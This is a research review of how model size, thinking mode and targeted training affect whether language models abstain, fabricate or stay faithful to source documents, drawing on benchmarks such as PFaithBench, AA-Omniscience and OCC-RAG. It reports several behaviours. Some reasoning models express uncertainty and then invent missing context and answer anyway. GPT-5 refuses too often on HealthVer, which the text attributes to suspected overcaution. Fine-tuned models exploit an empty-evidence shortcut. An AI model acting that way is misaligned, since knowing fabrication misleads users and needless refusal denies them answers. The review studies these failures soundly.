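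### Memorised answers

Zhang and colleagues found some internal knowledge leakage (correct answers that the context does not support) in every model, and it increased with size in most families. This agrees with the 2022 warning, since a larger model has learned more answers and can more often supply one that the passage lacks.

Leakage still accounts for less than half of over-answering. The Llama models had an average over-answering rate of 36.4% and a leakage rate of 14.7%, so about 60% of their unsupported answers were wrong. The Qwen3.5 models with thinking turned off averaged 35.3% over-answering and 8.8% leakage, so three-quarters of their unsupported answers were wrong. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, especially on multi-hop questions.

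The counterfactual passages test more directly whether a model answers from memory instead of from the passage. Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.5% of ConFiQA's questions correctly from the original passages, but only 29.6% from the counterfactual ones. For the 70B model, the figures were 85.5% and 30.3%. Having almost nine times as many parameters therefore made little difference to how often these models followed a passage that contradicted their training. With the counterfactual passages, the 70B model abstained 18.6% of the time and gave some other answer 51.1% of the time. The study does not report how many of those other answers matched the real-world fact, but memory is their most likely source.

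Small models did only slightly worse than large ones on the counterfactual questions. Qwen3-0.6B answered 43.6% correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 47.8%, although the 32B model led by ten points on the original passages (90.1% to 80.0%). Perhaps the smaller model had fewer memories to compete with the passage, but its poorer reading offset that advantage. The standard leakage measure misses answers drawn from memory on these questions, because they count as wrong when the reference answer is counterfactual.

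### Thinking mode

Twelve of the models were tested both with and without thinking, which kept size and training fixed. Thinking increased over-answering in ten of them, by 15 to 36 points. In Qwen3-32B, a typical case, thinking raised answer accuracy slightly, from 78.2% to 79.6%, but it also raised over-answering from 33.8% to 56.4% and lowered strict paired accuracy from 51.7% to 35.1%. The model's J fell from 58.1 to 39.6, so thinking did more than make it readier to answer questions in general.

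With thinking on, the two smallest Qwen3 models (0.6B and 1.7B) almost stopped abstaining and over-answered about 84% of the time. Their answer accuracy improved by about 15 points, which would look like clear progress on an accuracy-based leaderboard. All models also had instructions to reason step by step in their responses, so the comparison is between a short explanation and the kind of long trace the models learned to write during post-training, and it does not show that every kind of reasoning is harmful.

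One of the two exceptions, Qwen3.5-9B with thinking on, performed best in the study. It over-answered only 17.3% of the time and reached a strict paired accuracy of 64.4%, compared with 32.1% for the 4B model and 34.6% for the 27B model of the same family, also with thinking on. Its size does not explain this result, but the result shows that a 9-billion-parameter model can outperform both the 70-billion-parameter Llamas and a larger model from its own family on this test.

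Zhang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on checkable answers causes much of the over-answering, because it often treats a proper abstention as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues described the same incentive in their account of grading. Kirichenko and colleagues found some independent support when they compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary assistants they were fine-tuned from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy but generally made their abstention worse.

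Models seem to detect that a question is unanswerable at least some of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning traces that contained expressions of uncertainty but ended in a definite answer, often after the model had invented the missing context. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models have some internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, a lack of comprehension can't be the only reason they answer.

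### Errors when the source contains the answer

Size has a clearer association with fidelity on questions that a document does answer. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had ten models reason, with citations, through questions answerable from supplied passages. They examined the individual reasoning steps rather than only the final answers. A step counted as faithful if the passages supported every claim in it, or if it followed logically from them. Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps from 437 of the reasoning traces.

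| Models | Unfaithful steps |
|---|---|
| Three open models, 27–35B | 23.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 30.8% |
| Five open models, 7–14B | 43.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1% |

Pham and colleagues made the benchmark difficult by choosing traces on which three automatic judges disagreed, so these percentages are not typical error rates. This selection also complicates comparisons between models, because a trace with an error that every judge noticed was less likely to be included. The 20-point difference between the two groups of open models is large enough that size, or something that accompanies it, probably matters, but the true difference could be bigger or smaller.

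In the benchmark, 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. On the multi-hop questions, the most common error was a claim that no passage supported, at 46.2% of unfaithful steps. PFaithBench's answer accuracy would count these correct answers as successes despite the unfaithful steps, so it probably overstates how faithfully models use a sufficient context.

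The GRACE and PFaithBench results are consistent. GRACE requires a model to extract and combine facts accurately, but never to abstain. Larger models do better on it, just as they answer more accurately on PFaithBench. Qwen3 32B answered more accurately than Qwen3 14B, but it also answered more of the questions that the context could not settle.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests a similar skill in longer writing. Responses must stay accurate to a document and carry out the user's request. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of benchmarks, it has 1,719 examples with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and three language models judge first whether a response is eligible and then whether it is grounded in the document. Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's lighter and cheaper line of models,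 led the early results with 83.6%.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version that keeps the same prompts but uses different judge models, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. In both versions, the prompt writers had to make sure that the document could satisfy the request. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model summarises and answers faithfully, but little evidence of what it would do if the document lacked the information.

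### When nobody tells the model to abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about scale than the one PFaithBench's Llama results suggest. Their benchmark has over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including the 2018 reading test that the treaty question comes from. Many of the questions are not grounded tasks. Some rest on a false premise, some ask for an opinion, and some leave out an essential detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about the right drug dose for a dog.

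Averaged over all the datasets, Llama 3.1 models from 8 to 405 billion parameters differed little in how often they abstained when they should. Large commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, tended to rank highest, but their lead over much smaller open models was modest. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B performed best on average.

Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B appear in both studies, and on PFaithBench the 70B model over-answered 19.5 points less. The studies' results may differ because PFaithBench's prompts include an instruction to abstain if the context is insufficient, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measured what models do without such an instruction. When they added a carefully written system prompt, abstention improved. Larger models may be better at following an instruction to abstain but no more likely to abstain without one, although neither study tested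 this directly.

The mix of questions could also be responsible, since an average over 20 datasets can hide improvements on some and declines on others. On math problems with missing information, models that answered more accurately also abstained better, but on questions about events after a model's training, more accurate models abstained less well. The automatic judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, which makes small effects of model size hard to detect.

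How obvious it is that information is missing also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models in August 2026 with thinking mode off. A quarter of its 3,000 questions came with a short document in which a visible redaction mark replaced the requested value. Restoring the value in 259 of these documents created matched pairs much like PFaithBench's. Across all models, responses were correct for both versions in 95.8% of pairs, whereas no model exceeded 64.4% on PFaithBench. A redaction mark clearly shows that information is missing, but PFaithBench's edited passages read normally, so a model has to work out that they no longer support an answer.

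### Accuracy and wrong answers without documents

Closed-book tests show even more clearly why a measurement of restraint has to be separate from accuracy. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult factual questions to 36 models without documents or tools. The instructions said that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. With c correct answers, p partially correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, they calculated:

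- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. The next table shows some results from the benchmark's launch in November 2025. The paper reports the accuracies, Claude 4.1 Opus's index and the other three models' hallucination rates. The other figures are calculated from the formulas and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

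| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's smallest line of models, answered fewer than half as many correctly as GPT-5 but still had the better index, because it usually abstained when it could not answer correctly. However, the hallucination rates of GPT-5 and Haiku measure somewhat different tasks, because each rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Those were 61% of the questions for GPT-5 and 84% for Haiku, including many that GPT-5 could answer.

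Jackson and colleagues found that general capability did not reliably predict a good index score. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which are generally more capable. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. The index, like the other single scores, therefore needs to be reported with the accuracy figure.

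Baxi (2025) makes a stronger claim about model size, but the evidence for it is weaker. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* tested nine models in five-turn conversations about topics such as natural selection. Each model received a reference text cut off at various points, and an interviewer then asked for increasingly specific details. In the fourth turn, the interviewer mentioned something fictitious, such as the work of a nonexistent professor. The correlation between the logarithm of a model's parameter count and its robustness score was 0.083, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.58 to 0.68. That interval is wide enough to be compatible with a strong relationship in either direction, and Baxi acknowledges that the sample could detect only large effects.

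The paper also lists GPT-5 at 175 billion parameters and o4-mini at 25 billion, although OpenAI has not published the size of either. Its formula for robustness puts one kind of factual accuracy in the denominator, so greater accuracy can lower the score. GPT-5 scored 0.534, but with o4-mini's lower value for that component it would have scored 0.605. By the paper's own definitions, its main correlation of −0.817 means that models that responded more accurately to the fictitious claim tended to have lower robustness scores. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether size matters.

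A model's tendency to fabricate without documents may also be a poor guide to whether it will fabricate when given them. Three-quarters of Şenol and colleagues' questions were closed-book, about invented entities, recent events or obscure facts. Models' results on these three kinds of question correlated at 0.82 to 0.95 with one another, but at only −0.21 to 0.02 with their results on redacted documents. Nova Pro, an Amazon model, ranked tenth of 14 on invented entities and first on documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented entities and eleventh on documents. With only 14 models, the uncertainty intervals are wide enough to allow a moderate correlation. Still, someone choosing a model to read contracts should not rely on its closed-book hallucination rate.

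### Newer generations

Newer models do somewhat better on average. Şenol and colleagues compared four pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same family, and the newer model scored higher in all four. The average gain was 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines restraint, avoidance of wrong answers and calibration. The p-value was 0.125, the lowest possible with four pairs, so the comparison could not have reached statistical significance.

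These gains are small compared with the differences between developers. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.41, up 0.093 from GPT-4o-mini, which was the largest gain of the four. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored 0.78. Claude models took the top four positions, although the automatic scoring favoured them somewhat. It generally gave models less credit for restraint than human coders did, and this bias was weaker for Claude. The same four models still led when the researchers used human labels on a sample of 560 responses.

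PFaithBench includes a few pairs of older and newer models of similar size. From Gemma-2-27B to Gemma-4-31B, over-answering fell from 34.1% to 23.0% and strict paired accuracy rose from 49.2% to 57.6%. Llama-3.3-70B was no better than Llama-3.1-70B, with strict paired accuracies of 49.5% and 50.1%. From Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.6-27B, over-answering fell by 2.5 points with thinking off but rose by 3 points with thinking on. Newer models therefore do not always over-answer less, and an improvement in one thinking mode may not carry over to the other.

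### Differences in post-training

All of these studies compare finished models, and models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. A developer may train its small models to imitate a larger one, or give only its largest model the longest reinforcement learning run. Model families also differ in pretraining text, release date and how their developers reward abstention. When Llama-3.1-70B over-answers less than Llama-3.1-8B, the cause could be its size, a difference in post-training or both.

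Differences between models of similar size suggest how important these other factors can be. Olmo-3-7B over-answers 12.2% of the time and Gemma-2-9B 51.4%. That 39-point difference is twice the one between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Size can't account for it, but the comparison doesn't identify the cause, which might be the post-training data, the rewards, the pretraining or how each model interprets the benchmark's instructions. Developers generally don't publish enough detail for an outsider to tell.

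The evidence that size doesn't determine whether a model abstains rather than fabricates is much stronger than the evidence that targeted training determines it, because none of these comparisons keeps the model the same and changes only what it learns about abstaining.

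## Small specialised models compared with larger general ones

Small fine-tuned models have beaten much larger ones on some measures since at least 2022, when OpenAI introduced InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how GPT-3 models were fine-tuned on example responses and then by reinforcement learning on people's preferences. Human raters preferred the responses of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On closed-domain tasks, where a response should use only the information in the prompt, the tuned models made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time. These rates pool models of several sizes, so although they show that the training reduced fabrication, they don't show that the 1.3-billion-parameter model fabricated less than the largest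 GPT-3.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses. The models copied ChatGPT's style well, but their factual accuracy barely improved, and starting from a better base model helped more. This result is compatible with the previous one, despite the apparent conflict, because a model needs no new facts to keep to a prompt but does need them to answer factual questions from memory. Imitating ChatGPT also trains a small model to give many answers based on facts it hasn't learned, which is the situation Schulman warned about.

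### How OCC-RAG's developers made its training data

OCC-RAG, the pair of small models for document question answering, is a more direct test of whether training can replace size. Savkin and colleagues mid-trained the Qwen3 base models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on about 3.25 million synthetic questions with Wikipedia passages. Larger models wrote the questions, answers and reasoning traces, so training the small models still depends on large ones.

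About 2.78 million of the questions are single-hop. For each Wikipedia paragraph, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote ten short questions whose answers appear in it. The developers then added similar paragraphs from linked Wikipedia pages, so the trained model would have to find the right one.

Multi-hop questions are harder to generate, because a large model can write a good question and then get its own answer wrong. Savkin and colleagues avoided this by extracting a graph of facts from the training passages of MuSiQue, an existing multi-hop dataset, and choosing a path through the graph before generating the question. One path runs from Karen Hayes to the television series *24*, to its main character, Jack Bauer, and to the Counter Terrorist Unit. The resulting question is which unit the main character of the series featuring Karen Hayes belongs to. The path fixes the answer,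 so the large model only has to phrase the question. The method produced about 427,000 questions.

Another 43,000 examples, or 1.3% of the total, are unanswerable. To make them, the developers removed part of the necessary context and gave the rest to a small reading model that they had fine-tuned on SQuAD. If its answer no longer matched the original, they labelled the question unanswerable. These cases are difficult because relevant material remains. Without the passage about Jack Bauer, for example, the context would still name the series, and a model could supply the unit from what it learned about *24* in training.

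The weakness of this method is that a small reader can also fail when the context is still sufficient, and training on such mistakes would teach the model to abstain too often. As a second check, the developers had Qwen3.5-27B write a reasoning trace for every example and dropped any example labelled unanswerable that it answered.

Each trace contains an analysis of the question, an analysis of the sources, a summary combining the relevant facts, a verdict of ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE, and the answer, in that order. A model that has just written UNANSWERABLE is much less likely to go on to invent a name. The verdict also gives training a direct target. Without it, the model would have to learn whether a question is answerable from the wording of the answers alone. These benefits are plausible, but the paper includes no model trained without the verdict, so its effect is unknown.

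### OCC-RAG's results

Savkin and colleagues compared the two models with general-purpose models of up to 32 billion parameters. HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain multi-hop questions, each with ten passages, and TAT-QA contains questions about financial tables and text. On ConFiQA, the correct answer is the one that a counterfactual passage supports. The refusal test uses MuSiQue questions whose supporting passages have been replaced.

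The memorisation ratio, also from ConFiQA, is P_o / (P_o + P_c), where P_o is how often a model gives the original real-world answer and P_c is how often it gives the passage's answer. A lower ratio is better. All figures are percentages, and those in brackets were measured with thinking mode on.

| Model | Refusal | ConFiQA | Memorisation ratio | TAT-QA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
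| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.3 (70.0) | 59.7 (64.5) | 9.0 (8.2) | 62.5 (66.3) | 34.8 (41.8) | 13.2 (17.2) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.7 (82.8) | 64.8 (70.4) | 12.7 (8.3) | 74.4 (74.8) | 47.7 (60.9) | 20.1 (30.7) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.1 (84.0) | 69.7 (74.1) | 10.3 (7.5) | 76.9 (79.1) | 60.6 (67.1) | 33.1 (41.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 (90.3) | 75.9 (77.6) | 9.2 (6.9) | 72.9 (74.5) | 68.7 (70.3) | 39.3 (43.9) |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.6 (91.0) | 70.4 (78.3) | 13.1 (7.4) | 70.0 (74.0) | 68.3 (72.2) | 38.7 (45.6) |
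| Qwen3-32B | 80.7 (87.0) | 72.0 (75.8) | 11.5 (8.5) | 75.9 (76.7) | 70.9 (71.4) | 49.7 (49.3) |
| Pleias-RAG-1.2B | 21.9 | 37.3 | 25.3 | 8.4 | 48.5 | 15.0 |
| OCC-RAG-0.6B | 86.9 | 79.9 | 5.2 | 75.0 | 57.6 | 36.6 |
| OCC-RAG-1.7B | 87.2 | 81.4 | 5.0 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 38.2 |

The smaller OCC-RAG model scores 7.9 points higher on ConFiQA and 6.2 points higher on refusal than Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off, although Qwen has more than 50 times as many parameters. It scores about 13 points lower on the multi-hop questions. This fits the idea that training can teach a small model to keep to its passages but can't fully make up for weaker reading.

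With thinking on, the 32B model's refusal score rises to 87.0%, level with OCC-RAG-0.6B, and the gap on ConFiQA shrinks to 4.1 points. Qwen3-8B refuses more often than either OCC-RAG model with thinking on or off. The trained models' lead is more consistent on ConFiQA, where no general model in the study scored above 78.3%. The improvement there does not come only from practising the test's task, since none of the types of training data that Savkin and colleagues describe consists of counterfactual passages.

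The memorisation ratio indicates where the ConFiQA advantage comes from. OCC-RAG-0.6B gave the real-world answer on roughly 4% of questions and Qwen3-32B without thinking on roughly 9%. Fewer memorised answers therefore account for about five of the eight points between them. (These rates are approximate because the published figures are averages over three sets of questions.)

The developers' broader claim that the OCC-RAG models match or exceed general models two to six times larger does not hold on every test. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on beats OCC-RAG-0.6B by 3.3 points and ties OCC-RAG-1.7B.

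Specialisation doesn't guarantee good results. Pleias-RAG-1.2B, an earlier model for answering from documents and the source of OCC-RAG's reasoning format, scored below the general Qwen3-1.7B on every test except HotpotQA without thinking. Savkin and colleagues attribute its poor multi-hop results to a lack of multi-hop training data. Its 8.4% on TAT-QA is so low that the test's scoring may also not have suited its usual output. The developers of a competing model ran this comparison, and it is weak evidence about how Pleias-RAG performs in the format it was designed for.

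### What the OCC-RAG comparison favours

OCC-RAG had the advantage of a familiar format. Its test prompts had the same layout as its training prompts, and the test counted responses as refusals only if they contained "Not enough information", the phrase OCC-RAG had learned to write. General models therefore got no credit for declining in other words, but they did get credit for writing the phrase and then guessing.

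PFaithBench and the OCC-RAG study conflict on whether thinking makes Qwen3-0.6B abstain more often, and differences in scoring may partly explain why. In PFaithBench, the model abstained on 51.7% of insufficient contexts without thinking and on only about 16% with it. In the OCC-RAG study, thinking raised its refusal rate from 6.3% to 70.0%. The two studies also use different questions and numbers of passages, so scoring is only one possible cause. But if the same model's refusal rate without thinking can be 6% in one study and 52% in another, a lead of a few points on one of these tests is weak evidence that a model is more restrained in general.

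OCC-RAG was also trained on multi-hop questions that came from MuSiQue's training passages, and the refusal test uses MuSiQue questions. The researchers gave the general models no such training and tested them as released. The study therefore compares a small model trained for the task with a large one that wasn't. This helps someone choosing between a specialised model and an off-the-shelf one, but it doesn't show how the large model would compare after the same training.

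Another limitation of the refusal test is that it contains only unanswerable questions, so it can't show whether a model also refuses answerable ones. OCC-RAG-0.6B failed to correctly answer 63.4% of the answerable MuSiQue questions, and the study does not report how many of these failures were refusals.

However, the two sets of MuSiQue questions are counterparts, so each model's scores on them put limits on its strict paired accuracy. That accuracy can't exceed the lower of the two scores, and it must be at least their sum minus 100.

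| Model | Correct when answerable | Refuses when unanswerable | Possible strict paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC-RAG-0.6B | 36.6% | 86.9% | 23.5–36.6% |
| OCC-RAG-1.7B | 38.2% | 87.2% | 25.4–38.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 80.7% | 30.4–49.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 49.3% | 87.0% | 36.3–49.3% |

With thinking on, Qwen3-32B almost certainly does better than OCC-RAG-0.6B at answering a question correctly and also refusing the unanswerable version of the same question. The small model could match it only if OCC-RAG-0.6B refused the unanswerable version of nearly every question it answered correctly, while Qwen3-32B's correct answers and refusals overlapped as little as possible. OCC-RAG-0.6B has caught up with a model 50 times larger on refusal, but not on the combination of correct answers and refusals that a user of multi-hop search would want.

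The comparison between OCC-RAG-0.6B and Qwen3-0.6B is better controlled because the two models share a pretrained base. OCC-RAG-0.6B scores 15 points higher on ConFiQA and 17 points higher on refusal than Qwen3-0.6B does with thinking on, which is the Qwen model's better setting. Size can't explain these differences, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the mid-training produced them.

### Small models that only check for support

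A developer can also use a small model to decide whether the documents contain enough information to answer a question, and a large model to write the answer. Abbes and colleagues tested this arrangement with encoders as the small models. An encoder reads a question and a document together and outputs a label, such as "supported" or "unsupported". Because it does not generate text, nearly all of its capacity can go into the judgement.

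They fine-tuned several encoders and three Llama models on four datasets. SQuAD 2.0 is the 2018 reading test that the treaty question comes from, and NewsQA has questions about news articles. In the other two, the task is to judge whether a document is relevant to a search, on COVID-19 research in TREC-COVID and on a controversial topic in Touché. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA | TREC-COVID | Touché |
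|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (355M), fine-tuned | 90.2 | 88.5 | 75.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.2 | 55.3 | 37.5 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 56.8 | 84.0 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.9 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 82.2 | 86.4 | 74.2 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.9 | 79.4 | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 91.1 | 92.3 | 75.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.5 | 98.1 | 76.1 | 84.9 |
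| Claude 3.5 V2 | 92.5 | 96.7 | 79.2 | 85.4 |

RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, beats the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama on all four datasets, and by about nine points on the two question-answering sets. On TREC-COVID it is within half a point of GPT-4o, which fits Abbes and colleagues' description of the best encoders as performing close to the leading general models. But GPT-4o, which had no task-specific training in this study, is clearly better at judging whether a passage answers a question. RoBERTa-large makes more than twice as many errors as GPT-4o on SQuAD 2.0 (9.8% compared with 4.5%) and about six times as many on NewsQA (11.5% compared with 1.9%).

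Parameter count does not fully explain performance, even among small models. The fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B has almost three times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large but does little better than guessing on SQuAD 2.0. Abbes and colleagues suggest that encoders such as RoBERTa suit the task better because it amounts to matching a question's meaning to a document, while models like Llama learn to generate text.

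All the tests used single documents, so they did not cover the harder task of deciding whether ten passages together contain enough information. A checker of this kind also never sees the answer. Even if it correctly finds that a contract contains the notice period, the large model can still report the wrong number of days.

### Biomedical claims and the empty evidence field

Checking a scientific claim means deciding whether the evidence supports it, refutes it, or is inconclusive. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, fine-tuned three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on 1,008 examples, applying LoRA to compressed copies of the models. The best, Mistral-7B, outscored GPT-4o and GPT-5 on both datasets in the study.

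The study reports macro-F1. For each label, precision P is the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, and recall R is the share of true cases it finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the average over the three labels. On SciFact, a set of claims written by experts, the results were:

| Model | Supports | Refutes | Not enough information | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 86.5 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 88.4 |
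| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 87.7 | 82.3 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5 | 75.1 | 89.1 | 69.5 | 77.9 |

Kumar traced the perfect score to empty evidence fields in the prompts. In SciFact, "not enough information" means that the annotators had no evidence sentences to attach to the claim, so the evidence field was empty in all 243 training examples with this label and in those in the test set. Every other example had some evidence. A model could therefore get this label right by detecting the empty field, without reading the claim, and all the fine-tuned models learned to do so.

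Averaging only the other two labels changes the ranking. GPT-4o then scores 87.3, Mistral-7B 82.6 and GPT-5 82.1. Even with the easy label included, the difference between Mistral-7B and GPT-4o was not statistically significant (p = 0.46).

GPT-4o's mistakes on the empty fields were still failures of source fidelity. Given the claim that statins increase blood cholesterol and no evidence, it responded that the evidence refuted the claim. Statins lower cholesterol, so it presumably answered from memory. Training fixed this error, but a line of code that checks for an empty field would have fixed it too.

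A second dataset, HealthVer, doesn't have this shortcut. Its "not enough information" examples come with relevant but inconclusive evidence, such as studies suggesting that vitamin C might slightly shorten a cold when the claim is that it prevents colds. When Mistral-7B trained on SciFact was tested on HealthVer, its F1 for "not enough information" fell from 100 to 20.1. An encoder with the same training labelled only one of 727 such examples correctly.

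When Kumar trained Mistral-7B on 1,008 HealthVer examples instead, it reached a macro-F1 of 65.2 on that dataset, compared with 53.2 for GPT-4o and 42.4 for GPT-5. This is stronger evidence for the small model because the shortcut can't explain it. The advantage came mostly from recognising when evidence supports a claim, where Mistral-7B had an F1 of 71.1, GPT-4o 39.7 and GPT-5 15.9. All three were about equally good at recognising insufficient evidence, with F1 scores of 62 to 63.

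GPT-5 found only 8.8% of the supported claims on HealthVer, so its main problem was abstaining too often. It did the same on SciFact, where its recall for "not enough information" was 95.5% but its F1 was only 69.5, which implies that about 45% of its uses of the label were wrong. Kumar suspects that its training made it overcautious. The test conditions may also have contributed, because GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and had no examples of what HealthVer's annotators counted as support, whereas Mistral-7B had about a thousand. A fairer comparison would have given GPT-5 some labelled examples and allowed it to reason more.

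The small model lost its lead outside the dataset it was trained on. The copy trained on HealthVer scored 69.3 on SciFact, below GPT-4o's 85.6 and GPT-5's 77.9.

Other biomedical studies also have mixed results. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), which compares systems that have to produce evidence as well as a verdict, fine-tuning improved language models more consistently than retrieval did. However, the best fine-tuned model reached a macro-F1 of only 0.483, and classifiers that gave no evidence did better on the verdicts alone. In *SciClaims* (2025), by contrast, a general language model with no additional training labelled claims more accurately than MultiVerS, a fine-tuned verifier. The general model also returned far fewer "not enough information" labels. The developers consider this a benefit because users get more definite verdicts, but that depends on how many of those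 verdicts the evidence supports.

### Legal and tax research reports

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax databases, has published results for longer documents. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes two models that the company trained from open Qwen models with 397 billion and 35 billion parameters. The training was much broader than fine-tuning for fidelity, since it covered legal knowledge, values, writing and research as well as citation. The results are the company's own, and many of the tests are internal.

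One of the tests does measure grounding, by having the models search databases and write research reports with citations. An automatic pipeline split each report into claims and compared them with the sources cited in the same paragraph. A supported claim scored 1, a partly supported one 0.5 and an unsupported one 0. The company calls the average "factuality", but it measures whether the cited sources support the claims, not whether the claims are true. A separate completeness score measures how much of the content experts considered necessary is in the report.

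| Model | Legal factuality | Tax factuality | Journalism factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (starting model) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Snowdon-1.0-Large (intermediate) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.6-35B (starting model) | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Thomson-1.0-Small | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

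Chen and colleagues highlight a rise in legal factuality from 0.71 to 0.83 for the large model. That rise is relative to Snowdon, an intermediate version that the company had retrained to change its values on contested topics. The finished model's factuality is slightly worse than the original Qwen model's in all three fields, so the later training mostly recovered grounding lost in the earlier step. Completeness did improve over the original model, from 0.82 to 0.87 on the legal questions and from 0.63 to 0.75 on the tax questions.

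The 35-billion-parameter model is better evidence for the value of training. It improved on its starting model in all three fields, by as much as 0.21 in tax, and its legal and tax scores were the highest in the study. It led Claude Opus 4.8 by only 0.01 in both law and tax, too little to rank the two models on 53 legal and 48 tax questions. Still, the training appears to have brought a mid-sized model level with a leading general one at supporting its claims with citations.

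However, its reports covered less of the necessary legal content than Claude Opus 4.8's (0.81 compared with 0.89), and its relevance score on legal questions fell to 0.86, from 0.99 for its starting model. A model can raise its factuality by writing fewer or safer claims. GPT-5.4's journalism reports had the highest factuality of any model in the table, at 0.93, but a completeness of 0.37.

The factuality test contains no questions that the sources can't answer, so it does not measure abstention. The closest measure is a robustness score that combines tests of whether a model detects missing facts in a legal question and whether it avoids relying on overruled precedents. The score rose from 48.7 to 56.3 for the small model and fell from 66.7 to 60.3 for the large one. Chen and colleagues do not report results for detecting missing facts separately.

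### The same training at different sizes

Studies that train models of several sizes in the same way can show what advantage larger models still have. In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about tables and to cite the cells they relied on at each step of their reasoning.

They first used SFT on about a thousand reasoning traces written by Claude Opus 4.5. They checked the traces' format and whether the cited cells existed, but not whether the cells supported the reasoning. They then used GRPO with a reward that included a faithfulness score, based on a small language model's estimates of whether the contents of the cited cells implied the text of each step. The table shows average faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

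| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.008 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3B | 0.015 | 0.269 | 0.735 |
| Llama 8B | 0.006 | 0.288 | 0.972 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.040 | 0.149 | 0.847 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.946 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.086 | 0.234 | 0.977 |

The scores before training are low partly because the models often failed to produce the required format. The scores after SFT are more informative, because by then almost every response had the right format. On this measure of faithfulness, RL with the right reward helped far more than a larger model did. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters raised Llama's score after SFT by only 0.10, while RL raised even the smallest Llama's score by 0.29. Qwen 1.5B with RL scored about three times as high as Llama 8B without it.

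Size mattered again once all the models were trained with that reward. Llama 1B scored 0.480 and Llama 8B scored 0.972, so a developer using the same data and method would still get a more faithful model by starting with the larger one. The advantage was much smaller in the Qwen family, where the 3B model already scored close to the maximum.

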